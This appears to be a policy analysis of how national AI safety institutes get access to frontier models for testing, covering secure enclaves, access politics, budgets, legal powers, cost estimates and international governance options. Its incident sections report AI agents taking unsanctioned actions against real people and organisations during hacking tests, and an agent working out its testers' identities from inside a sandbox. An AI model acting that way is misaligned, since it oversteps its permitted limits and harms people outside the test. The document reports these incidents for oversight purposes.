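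The simplest way to give testers access is in a secure room, where the developer or a government runs the model on computers cut off from the internet. Testers work under supervision and leave with only the notes and results that both sides have approved. They can have very deep access, including to the model's internals. But a small institute would have to send its experts abroad for weeks, and the host could watch what they typed.

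A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides' secrets without the travel. It is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. A test would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the institute agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
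3. The developer sends in the model and the institute sends in its questions, both encrypted. The enclave gets the keys only if the fingerprint is right.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and marks the answers inside the enclave.
5. Only the agreed output leaves, such as a score for each task.

The enclave can also record a fingerprint of the model's parameters. If the developer later published a fingerprint of the model it released, the institute could check whether that was the model it had tested. An ordinary connection to the developer's computers would not allow this check.

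Step 5 is the hardest. Evaluators read transcripts to find cheating and broken tasks, which a score alone doesn't show. If the transcripts leave the enclave, the developer may worry about revealing how the model works, and the institute about revealing its questions. The two sides could have another AI model read the transcripts inside the enclave, but automated judges were often too lenient in the joint tests. Elicitation is also difficult, because a team needs to see what went wrong with its last prompts to improve them.

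Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it is currently far too slow for a long test of a large model. No institute appears to have published results from testing an unreleased frontier model with either method, so the case for both is mostly theoretical.

Neither method would have helped the UK institute in September. The White House's stated concern was who learned about the models first, and the British would have learned what the models could do even from a perfectly secure test. The methods would not have avoided the June order either, because it covered remote use by foreigners. Secure access can remove a developer's fear of theft, which might make it easier to persuade the developer to admit more institutes, but the US government would still have to agree.

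### Why some institutes got access and others didn't

Nobody hands out models at random, so the pattern of access is observational evidence, and several explanations fit parts of it.

The best evidence that Washington's position mattered is the UK institute's record of testing Anthropic's models over the year. The institute tested models in April and June, did not test Mythos 5.1 or, reportedly, Opus 5.5 in September, and apparently tested Mythos 5.2 in November, after the White House had changed its position. Britain's laws on the matter didn't change in that time, and the institute's competence is very unlikely to have collapsed and recovered within a few months.

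Another change, besides the White House's request, was the institute's report on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was permitted to do during the institute's hacking tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then. Less than a month after the report, Anthropic did not give the institute the next Mythos model.

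Only the timing suggests that the incident led to the request. The White House official gave a different reason, and the request also covered OpenAI, whose models weren't involved in the incident. In October Anthropic published its own analysis alongside the institute's independent report, which suggests that the two were still cooperating. The incident could have made American officials more cautious, and the institute's tighter controls could have reassured them later, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

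Butcher writes that a White House order, which he dates to September, prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had already restricted the model when it launched on September 1. The request may have been older than the reports of it, as the official's phrase "every new frontier model" implies. Anthropic may also have acted first, either because the June controls had made it careful or because it expected officials to object. Its announcement mentioned coordination with the US government but did not say who had decided what.

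OpenAI's sharing of GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with nearly every explanation for why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If American policy was to review each frontier model before the British saw it, the British institute should not have been testing Astra in the week of its release, unless the American review had already finished. Mythos 5.1's hacking ability alone can't explain Anthropic's decision either, because OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as critical and still shared the model. The two companies may have interpreted the government's wishes differently.

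We can learn less from comparing countries, since no other foreign institute seems to have had regular early access to lose. Herbie Bradley told CEPA that Britain's partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on its place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group. Canada and Australia also belong to the group and have AI institutes, but CEPA's account does not include either in the first Mythos tests. Membership may help, but it isn't enough to guarantee early access, and it didn't protect Britain's access in September.

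The UK institute's skill is another plausible reason for its access. It hired people from leading developers, which CEPA credits with building the companies' trust. Access probably also builds skill, because experts want to work where they can test unreleased models, and each test teaches the staff something that other institutes can't learn. So the record doesn't show how much early access Japan or Canada would gain by hiring more experts.

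Neither the governments nor the companies have published several basic facts that would help to separate these explanations, including the date of the White House's request, whether it was in writing, what the American review consisted of and how long it took. It is unclear whether the restored access has conditions, such as a fixed delay after the American tests, or whether it extends to any other ally. The UK institute may never have tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic released a newer model within ten weeks.

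## Staff, money and control over testing, country by country

Early access is of little use to an institute without the staff, computers and money to run a test. Several studies from 2026 compare countries, but they cover laws and formal roles much better than resources.

### Money and staff

In June 2023 the British science department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 its new AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, which the institute called one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. It has taken on much more testing since, so it probably has more researchers in 2026. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme whose funding had reached £27 million by February 2026. That money comes partly from partners and pays for 60 research projects, so it isn't a measure of the institute's testing budget.

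*AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unofficial online list, gives funding figures for four other countries. It lists S$10 million a year for Singapore's institute and C$50 million over five years for Canada's, each worth between US$7 million and US$8 million a year. India's figure is 20 crore rupees, a little over US$2 million. For South Korea, the list gives more than 30 staff and an annual budget of 10 to 20 million won, or roughly US$10,000. That is too little to pay even one employee, so the figure is presumably missing some zeros. The other figures may be right, but they need checking against official budgets.

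Even accurate budgets would be hard to compare. France's institute combines several existing public bodies, whose staff also have other work. The EU's AI Office enforces a law as well as evaluating models. South Korea's institute belongs to a larger research institute, which may cover some of its costs. An institute that rents computers records the cost as spending, but one that uses a national supercomputer may not.

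### Legal powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and territories and the European Union. The researchers chose places where no locally based company had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which leaves out the United States and China. They read the original laws, guidance and strategies, and recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents, as well as confirmed gaps. Outside experts checked the findings for each place. The data run to 30 July 2026.

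Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which six are in binding law. Two of the six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, bind the company that built the model. (They write in their abstract that only the EU has such a duty, which doesn't match their account of the Korean law.) Ninety of the 136 provisions involve self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent third party.

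*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists voluntary testing agreements between the United States and five developers. The government was only considering mandatory reviews when the last three agreements began, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The table lists these powers alongside what is known about each country's resources. A dash means a comparable figure is missing, not that the country spends nothing.

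| Institute | Staff or money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK | More than 30 technical researchers (2024) | None; companies choose which models to submit |
| US | — | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
| EU | — | Can demand access to a model; the Commission can fine its provider |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year (unofficial) | None |
| Japan | — | None, though government buyers require suppliers to test |
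| South Korea | More than 30 staff (unofficial) | None for the institute; a national law binds developers |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (unofficial) | None |
| France | — | None for the institute; EU law applies |
| India | 20 crore rupees (unofficial) | None |
| Kenya | — | None documented; a bill would have a regulator accredit AI auditors |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers on the list, but the European Commission is still building the capacity to use them and has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. The UK's institute has years of practice but no statutory mandate. Canada, like the UK, has chosen to build capacity first. Its 2026 strategy promises to expand its institute, and an expert told Schwab and colleagues that the national research council had recently advertised for a frontier-evaluation function.

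Kenya's institute belongs to the Network but isn't among the eleven evaluation bodies, probably because the study includes a body only if one of the legal or policy documents names it. The study also excludes defence and national security, where governments may well keep some of their rules on testing for hacking and weapons. It counts one provision for each section of a document, so a long guide can count for more than a short law. New South Wales alone supplies 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. The categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well on them.

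### Who designed the tests and who controlled the computers

An institute with staff and a budget may still spend its time on someone else's test, so Adan and colleagues looked at who made the decisions. They searched for evaluations of AI in African languages or settings between November 2022 and December 2025, found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed their disagreements.

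They distinguished two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what counts as a harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models. They also judged how independent the African participants were, meaning whether a team could choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone else's approval.

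| Project | Design | Computers and models | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's test in ten languages (Kenya's part) | Others | Others | None |
| Network's test of agents (Kenya's part) | Partly Kenya | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study of medical models | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Others | Others | Not assessed |
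| Uhura, science and truthfulness in six languages | African | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench, 64 languages | African | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | African | Others | Partial |
| Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
| InkubaLM, a South African language model | African | Partly African | Partial |
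| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study, Uganda | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in South African tweets | African | African | High |

A shortage of hardware doesn't fully explain this. The Barcelona team trained its ultrasound model on one consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and ten African co-authors got credit for collecting images, but nobody at those hospitals had a documented part in design or analysis.

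Several other projects got access to computers but had trouble keeping it. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of money, credits and access. None of the programmes the projects used offers long-term access that renews automatically, so a team has to apply again to test next year's models. A team that gets credits from a developer whose models it tests may have to ask that company for more just after criticising it.

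No African team that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. A team without computers was therefore very unlikely to score high.

Some of the paper's coding is also debatable. Its rules count free credits from a provider as partial control. The paper codes InkubaLM this way because it ran on Microsoft credits, but codes Uhura and AfroBench as having no control, although both also used credits. There may be a good reason for the difference, since both projects also needed outside help or access to companies' closed models. But if credits had been coded the same way throughout, some projects would have moved from the "dependent innovation" group to the "constrained independence" group.

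### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

African projects might have little control simply because money is short. To check this, Adan and colleagues also coded the Network's three joint exercises, in which most participants are rich countries. They made one record for each of the ten institutes in each exercise it joined. This gave 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Seven records are nearly blank because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it.

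| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Authors on the third exercise's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | — |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
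| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya had a larger part in designing the third exercise, to which it contributed fraud tasks. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them using its own guide, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. When the automated judges did badly in Kiswahili, Kenyan staff could report the problem, but they had no documented right to change the judge or rerun the test.

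Canada has no documented model runs either, even though it is rich and has one of the larger groups of authors, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The EU's AI Office had the reverse role in the third exercise, running hacking tests that others had designed.

Japan's record is a good reason not to treat these roles as a measure of ability. Japan helped lead the second exercise and ran its own tests, but it has no recorded model runs in the third, five months later. It had not lost the ability to run models in that time, so the institutes had presumably divided the work differently.

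Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative. They worked only from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so some contributions may have gone undocumented. They classify both of Kenya's roles as "extractive collaboration", which seems harsh for a project in which Kenyan staff wrote tasks and became co-authors. The two exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the second dataset doesn't independently confirm the first. Because there are so few cases, Adan and colleagues present the link between infrastructure and independence as a documented pattern and make no statistical claim.

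Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computers of its own.

### A readiness survey of 24 countries

The third study, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), covers more of the world, including the United States and China, though not Kenya. A group led by researchers at two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then combined the answers into 22 indicators, each graded from S (the best) to D. The two highest grades count as "relatively stable arrangements". The cutoff was 31 August 2026.

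| Indicator | Share of countries with one of the top two grades |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Research on safety and risk | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

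At most nine of the 24 countries therefore have stable arrangements for the kind of testing that frontier evaluation requires. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the poorest group. That group has only three members, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so one unusual country could change its result considerably.

The grades are a poor guide to what a government institute can do, because the survey also counts the work of companies. A country can get the second-highest grade for testing if domestic organisations have published adversarial tests of particular models and evaluations of whole systems. A private developer could do both, even if the government had never tested anything.

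The survey also treats funding as a yes-or-no question, so a country with a tiny research grant and one with a national programme would both get a "yes". The World Internet Conference group warns that finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that a country lacks one, and it declines to combine the grades into a ranking. Used cautiously, the survey supports the same broad conclusion as the study of twenty jurisdictions, that many governments have written strategies and set up bodies but fewer have put in place the harder parts of testing and enforcement.

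### What a small institute might cost

A government starting from nothing would have to decide what to leave out of its testing. France's institute, INESIA, has published advice on this, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. It advises evaluators to first identify the decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should then start with light tests, go deeper only if those find something, and state the work's limits in the report.

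Suppose Kenya's institute can afford only one project. It could repeat a British test of whether a model helps people make pathogens, or it could test whether agents will run mobile-money scams in Kiswahili. The scam test could lead a bank to block a product or a regulator to issue a warning. The pathogen test might be more important for the world, but a small repeat with weaker access is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

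Computing for modest questions can cost very little. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird's speech study used about 20 hours of high-end chip time, which would cost about $60 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Preparing the 270 hours of training audio must have taken far more effort.

Tests of agents cost more, and the token limit largely determines how much more. In the Network's hacking exercise, a model that used its full 2.5 million tokens in all ten attempts at the 40 harder tasks would get through

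40 × 10 × 2.5 million = 1 billion tokens

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, this costs $2,000. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, which the British institute has used in some of its tests, the maximum rises to 40 billion tokens, which would cost $80,000. Testing ten models a year would cost up to $20,000 at the lower limit and $800,000 at the higher one. Actual bills should be lower, since many attempts end early.

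An institute might rent 40 chips to run an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3. At $3 an hour per chip, a week would cost about $20,000.

Staff would probably be the largest fixed cost. Eight people at an average of $80,000 each, including overheads, would cost $640,000 a year. Adding the two computing budgets brings the total to roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million a year, excluding secure premises, outside experts and equipment. This estimate is rough, and salaries differ greatly between Nairobi and London, but it suggests that a lower-middle-income country could afford to test public models in its own languages, check local products and read other institutes' logs.

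Free software lowers the cost further. The AI Security Institute has released tools for reading long transcripts and a program, optstop, that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough and continues where they are still uncertain. A small team could therefore spend its tokens on tasks where more attempts would improve its estimates.

A model can get a reassuringly low score on a light test only because it ran out of tokens, so the French advice to start with light tests works badly if a government treats a low score as clearance. It works best when the government uses light tests to choose where to test more thoroughly.

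### The extra cost of dangerous tests

None of these estimates includes the cost of testing a model with its safeguards off. The July 2026 incident at the British institute, in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations, gives some idea of the extra expense. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which records 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. The attempts were unsuccessful, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated.

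Testers had disabled some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Adding such an instruction costs almost nothing. Making sure that an agent can't do damage if it ignores the instruction is much more expensive, because it requires isolated networks, limits on each connection, and people or software monitoring the test.

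The response also took a lot of work. The institute ended the tests, disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the authorities. Its staff then had to investigate, write a 35-page technical report and rebuild parts of the testing environment. On 1 October, two months after the incident, the institute described the new security measures and said that some of the work was still unfinished.

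A small institute could avoid much of this expense by testing agents only in simulations with no internet connection, but it would still need someone who could check that the simulation was sealed and leaked no information. In April 2026 the British institute put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform, with some countermeasures already in place. The agent still worked out the institute's name, one staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

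## Arguments for spreading, pooling or concentrating the testing

A government that can't afford to run dangerous tests itself could rely on a foreign institute, divide the work with other countries, or help pay for a shared institute. Each option has supporters, but most of them write about AI governance in general and don't specify who would run which test.

### A few expert hubs

The first argument for concentrating testing in a few hubs is that specialists are scarce. Herbie Bradley told CEPA that the British institute owed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and "attracting top talent". If a dozen governments tried to copy it, they would compete for the same small group of specialists, and most would probably end up with weak teams. Hubs would also limit how many people have dangerous knowledge and save developers from repeating the same test for every government.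 CEPA concludes that London is, for now, the best place to get an independent appraisal.

Some industry leaders would prefer an American hub, at least for setting standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body. The shortage of specialists is a real problem, even though developers have an obvious interest in dealing with fewer testers and a Google policy fellow wrote CEPA's commentary.

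Every country that relies on a hub also shares its weaknesses. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September, any government counting on a British report had to go without it. A hub may also be better at testing for some dangers than others. METR, for example, specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves and keep running without help, and Apollo Research in testing for deception. Bradley himself doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

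Supporters of hubs can reply that most countries cannot realistically test a model like Mythos themselves, so without a British report they would have no report at all. This argument is good for unreleased models but weak for open-weight models and local products, which small institutes can test.

### Specialists that accept each other's results

A network could instead let each institute specialise. Singapore might test models in many languages while Britain tested their ability to hack, and each would accept the other's results.

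The World Internet Conference report recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They would agree on how to classify risks, set test conditions and present results. Evaluators would report a model's harmful abilities separately from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on.

China is outside the Network, but Chinese researchers helped lead the report containing the proposal, and staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed. Although the report doesn't represent any country's position, it suggests that some Chinese researchers and companies consider mutual recognition a reasonable long-term goal.

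Rival governments would have to trust each other's test results, though. If a Chinese institute reported that a new Chinese model was poor at hacking, American officials might suspect the institute of protecting a national champion, and Chinese officials could suspect the American institute of the same. An honest specialist could also make a mistake, and if it were the only member testing for biological weapons, the others probably wouldn't notice. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference survey have stable arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

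Members could address the problem of trust by repeating a sample of each other's tests. This is fairly easy with open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes have already tested for themselves. China would find it much harder to check an American result on a closed model, which it would need permission to test. Mutual recognition would therefore give Chinese officials findings they couldn't get on their own, which might be a reason for Washington to refuse.

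### Regional pooling

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers pool their capability regionally, alongside other measures, including negotiated guarantees of access and the use of open models. Their argument, which is about AI capability in general, is that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, so few others can build much alone. Testing should be easier to pool than training, since a secure laboratory costs about the same whether it serves one country or ten.

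Pooling could also give poorer countries more say in what gets tested. Schwab and colleagues cite work by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who found that international AI governance sidelines these countries' priorities and that national and regional strategies are the most promising remedy. For instance, no African state was among the eleven non-members that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty. An African institute could test for mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili and Hausa without first persuading institutes in London or Singapore that it mattered.

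If ten countries without a frontier developer pool their testing, they still won't have one. They would also have to agree on where to put a shared laboratory, whose languages to test first, and who may read a report about weaknesses in one member's hospitals.

The European Union is the best answer to the objection about access, because its market is large enough to give developers some reason to comply with a legal right to test their models. Few other regions have both a market of that size and institutions that can pass common laws. Elsewhere, a regional institute would probably be most useful for testing open models and local products.

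### One international body

Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an AI version of the IAEA could grow out of the network of AI institutes. The institutes would first run frontier evaluations and develop their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, start monitoring whether countries comply, and eventually trial data centre inspections.

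Under Belfield's plan, countries would have an incentive to join because only those with certified regulation could import advanced chips. He argues that this might be easier to enforce than nuclear controls. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The plan depends on AI progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers could spread training over many sites.

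*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. Its members would agree on minimum standards and write them into national law. National regulators would license the developers and large data centres in their own countries, and the international body would check whether each country had adopted the rules and could enforce them. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country chips.

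Aviation already works somewhat like this. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries can supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that fails. Under the AI proposal, a small country could also ask the international body to monitor companies on its behalf, which would be cheaper than building its own agency. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA and compared its inspections to lift inspections, where a notice from the building's owner would be less convincing than one from an outside inspector.

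Trager and colleagues think advanced techniques would probably leak if an international body inspected the leading developers, and they note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn secrets. They therefore propose that home governments inspect those developers instead. People who write international standards might still learn sensitive information, but Trager and colleagues think this danger "should not be overstated", since some tests, such as those for bias, require little knowledge of frontier AI.

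This reduces the risk of leaks by giving up much of what other countries might want from an international body. American officials would still supervise the testing of American models, and everyone else would get an assurance that the American system was sound. It is also hard to imagine the sanction being applied. If the United States failed its certification, other members would have to stop importing products made with American AI, even though many of their own companies depend on American AI.

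The US government opposes the whole approach. In September 2026, a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

Supporters have two replies. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start without the rest and expand later. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could make governments willing to accept significant change, and recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties for that moment. Drafting a treaty in advance takes little effort and seems sensible, but it can't help prevent the crisis if governments will sign only afterwards.

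### Testing at home, and the argument about sovereignty

The June 2026 export order made national control more attractive. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that cutting off access to Fable caused "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI". A government with its own institute can choose its own questions, test its own hospitals' software and keep the results secret. It also doesn't have to explain to voters why it trusted a foreign agency.

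The principle of subsidiarity, which Rost defines as placing authority at the lowest level where it can function effectively, favours national testing where countries can do it well. This includes tests in local languages but mostly excludes the most dangerous tests on unreleased models, because independence doesn't give a country the specialists or the developer's permission it needs to run them. Trager and colleagues add that regulating country by country will probably leave some places with inadequate rules and others with disjointed ones.

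A narrower argument for national capacity is that countries without frontier developers need to be able to evaluate models more than they need to train them. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states cannot train models at the leaders' pace but can control data, governance, and how models are run and deployed within their borders. Evaluation fits with the things these states can control, and it costs far less than training. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65, so a thousand attempts would cost about £65,000. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars each.

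Security, as well as cost, is a reason for a country to put evaluation before building its own model. Suppose Portugal trained a national model that was two years behind the frontier. Criminals attacking Portuguese hospitals would use the best model they could get, so Portugal would still need to know what foreign models could do. That knowledge could help it decide which systems to patch first and which products not to buy.

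Evaluation is no substitute for access, however. If Washington cut off a model that Portuguese banks used to find flaws in their software, even an excellent report on the model wouldn't help them find more. Portugal would also get few of the economic gains that make governments want their own models.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht criticises the pursuit of sovereignty more broadly. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he sees it as a misjudged reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery", where they absorb the disruption AI causes but get few of its benefits. Leicht also thinks that the countries' attempts to constrain frontier developers through domestic regulation were never very effective and are now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and no international agreement can bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry. He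 wants the countries to concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

This is a strong argument against building a national institute in the hope of forcing American companies to change their models, but a much weaker one against testing a chatbot before a local clinic adopts it, which is part of governing how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues agree with Leicht that these countries can't write binding treaties for frontier developers on their own, but think the countries can build the "operational machinery" around such agreements. An institute can also influence a developer without legal power over it. OpenAI, for example, fixed the weaknesses that Britain's institute had found in GPT-5.

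### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to use its institute's reputation to secure an international agreement. Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, Manthorpe reported that AI was not a priority for him. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 22 September Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal. On 30 November he announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact".

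*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

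Only the principle about independent experts deals directly with testing, and it doesn't settle who chooses the experts, which models they may see before release, or whether one country must accept another's results. The AI Security Institute may answer some of these questions in the details of new international standards, which it is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation. In practice, this would make Britain a hub serving more users. The government has put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so the sum isn't the institute's budget.

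The plan needs both the United States and China, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*. Washington's opposition to new oversight bodies makes an international inspectorate very unlikely, though it needn't rule out a set of principles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, names China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as further obstacles. Its title means "coalition of the willing", which suggests a smaller agreement if the full one fails.

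Britain is also asking other countries to support independent checks that its own law doesn't require. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, even though Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. This order is defensible because Britain lacks the EU's large market and America's influence over the developers, so a British law alone might lead companies to release their models elsewhere first. But other governments may wonder why they should accept a duty that Britain has not yet accepted itself.

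### Three testers and one blind spot

Most of these designs would have institutes share methods so that they can compare results. But one of the main reasons for having several institutes is that one may catch what another has missed, and shared methods can make this less likely. Rost lists redundancy and institutional diversity among the things that keep an oversight system working under stress, and an invented example shows why it needs both.

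Three institutes test a model that really is dangerous, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose they all use the same testing tool, and the tool has a blind spot that hides the danger 20% of the time. Each institute still misses the danger 30% of the time overall, so in the other 80% of cases its own chance of a miss must be 12.5% (because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). The chance that all three miss it is

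0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202, or about 20%

The chance that every institute misses the danger is now more than seven times as high, even though no institute has become worse at detecting it. Adding institutes that use the same tool barely helps, because even a hundred of them would all miss the danger 20% of the time.

| Arrangement | All three miss the danger | All three agree | At least one misses the danger |
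|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent institutes | 2.7% | 37% | 66% |
| Three with the shared tool | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| Two with the shared tool, one independent | 6.4% | 49% | 57% |

The institutes agree twice as often when they share the tool, so anyone who judged the network by how well its members' results matched would consider the tool a great success.

Replacing one of the three with an institute that uses its own tool cuts the chance that all three miss the danger from 20% to 6.4%. Even if the newcomer were less skilled than the others and missed the danger half the time, the chance would be about 11%, still much lower than with a third skilled user of the shared tool. A small institute with unusual methods can therefore be more useful to a network than you would expect from its own scores.

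A single expert hub that missed the danger only 10% of the time would do better than the three institutes with the shared tool, but worse than three independent ones. So the case for a hub depends on how much better its experts are and on how different the other institutes' methods would be, and nobody has measured either.

The 2.7% is certainly too optimistic for real institutes, because they read the same research and often use the same software and automated judges. A common protocol still helps institutes find faults, so the best compromise is probably to require one run with agreed settings and one without.

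Variety also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent institutes wrongly reports a danger in 5% of safe models, at least one will do so for about 14% of them. A false alarm is usually easier to correct than a missed danger, because the other institutes can ask to see the logs of the supposed attack, and no such logs exist for a danger that everyone missed.

Even good redundancy is of limited use if nobody compares the results. Rost describes how American states use several different computer tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Because the tools differ, one bad tool can't spoil sentencing across the country. But no national body monitors them, and the states don't share data on how well they work, so one state can keep using a tool after another state has found its faults.

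### Dependence on one government or one company

Spreading the testing across many institutes can also leave a single point of failure, because it doesn't spread control over the models. If thirteen countries had signed separate agreements to test Mythos 5 remotely, all of them would have lost access when Anthropic switched the model off in June.

The access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend could help a little, for instance by letting an institute finish a test it had already begun. But a guarantee would be useful only if both the developer and the US government signed it.

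A hub can also become too dependent on the companies it tests. Its staff may have worked for them, and it needs their goodwill for access to their next models. There is no public evidence that the British institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell. With several institutes, a developer would gain less by shutting out a harsh critic, since the others could publish the same criticism. That protection disappears if the developer can give access only to friendly institutes. Institutes could prevent this by jointly insisting that a developer admit all of them or none, though it might then refuse them all.

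Concentration also leaves local dangers untested. A hub in London has little reason to hire Telugu speakers, even though the joint exercises found attacks that worked in one language and failed in another. Sending a local institute a British tool doesn't necessarily solve this. The World Internet Conference report sensibly suggests judging such help by whether people use, maintain and update the tools.

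### Leaks, conflicting demands and lenient testers

If each institute that holds a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others, the annual chance of at least one leak rises from 2% with one institute to about 18% with ten. This is a good reason to limit who holds unreleased models and working methods for attacking them, but a much weaker reason to limit who sees scores or edited logs. A network could therefore share its checking widely while keeping its most dangerous tests in a few places.

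Developers may also face conflicting demands. For example, the British institute has asked companies not to log its tests, while another government might require complete logs for auditing.

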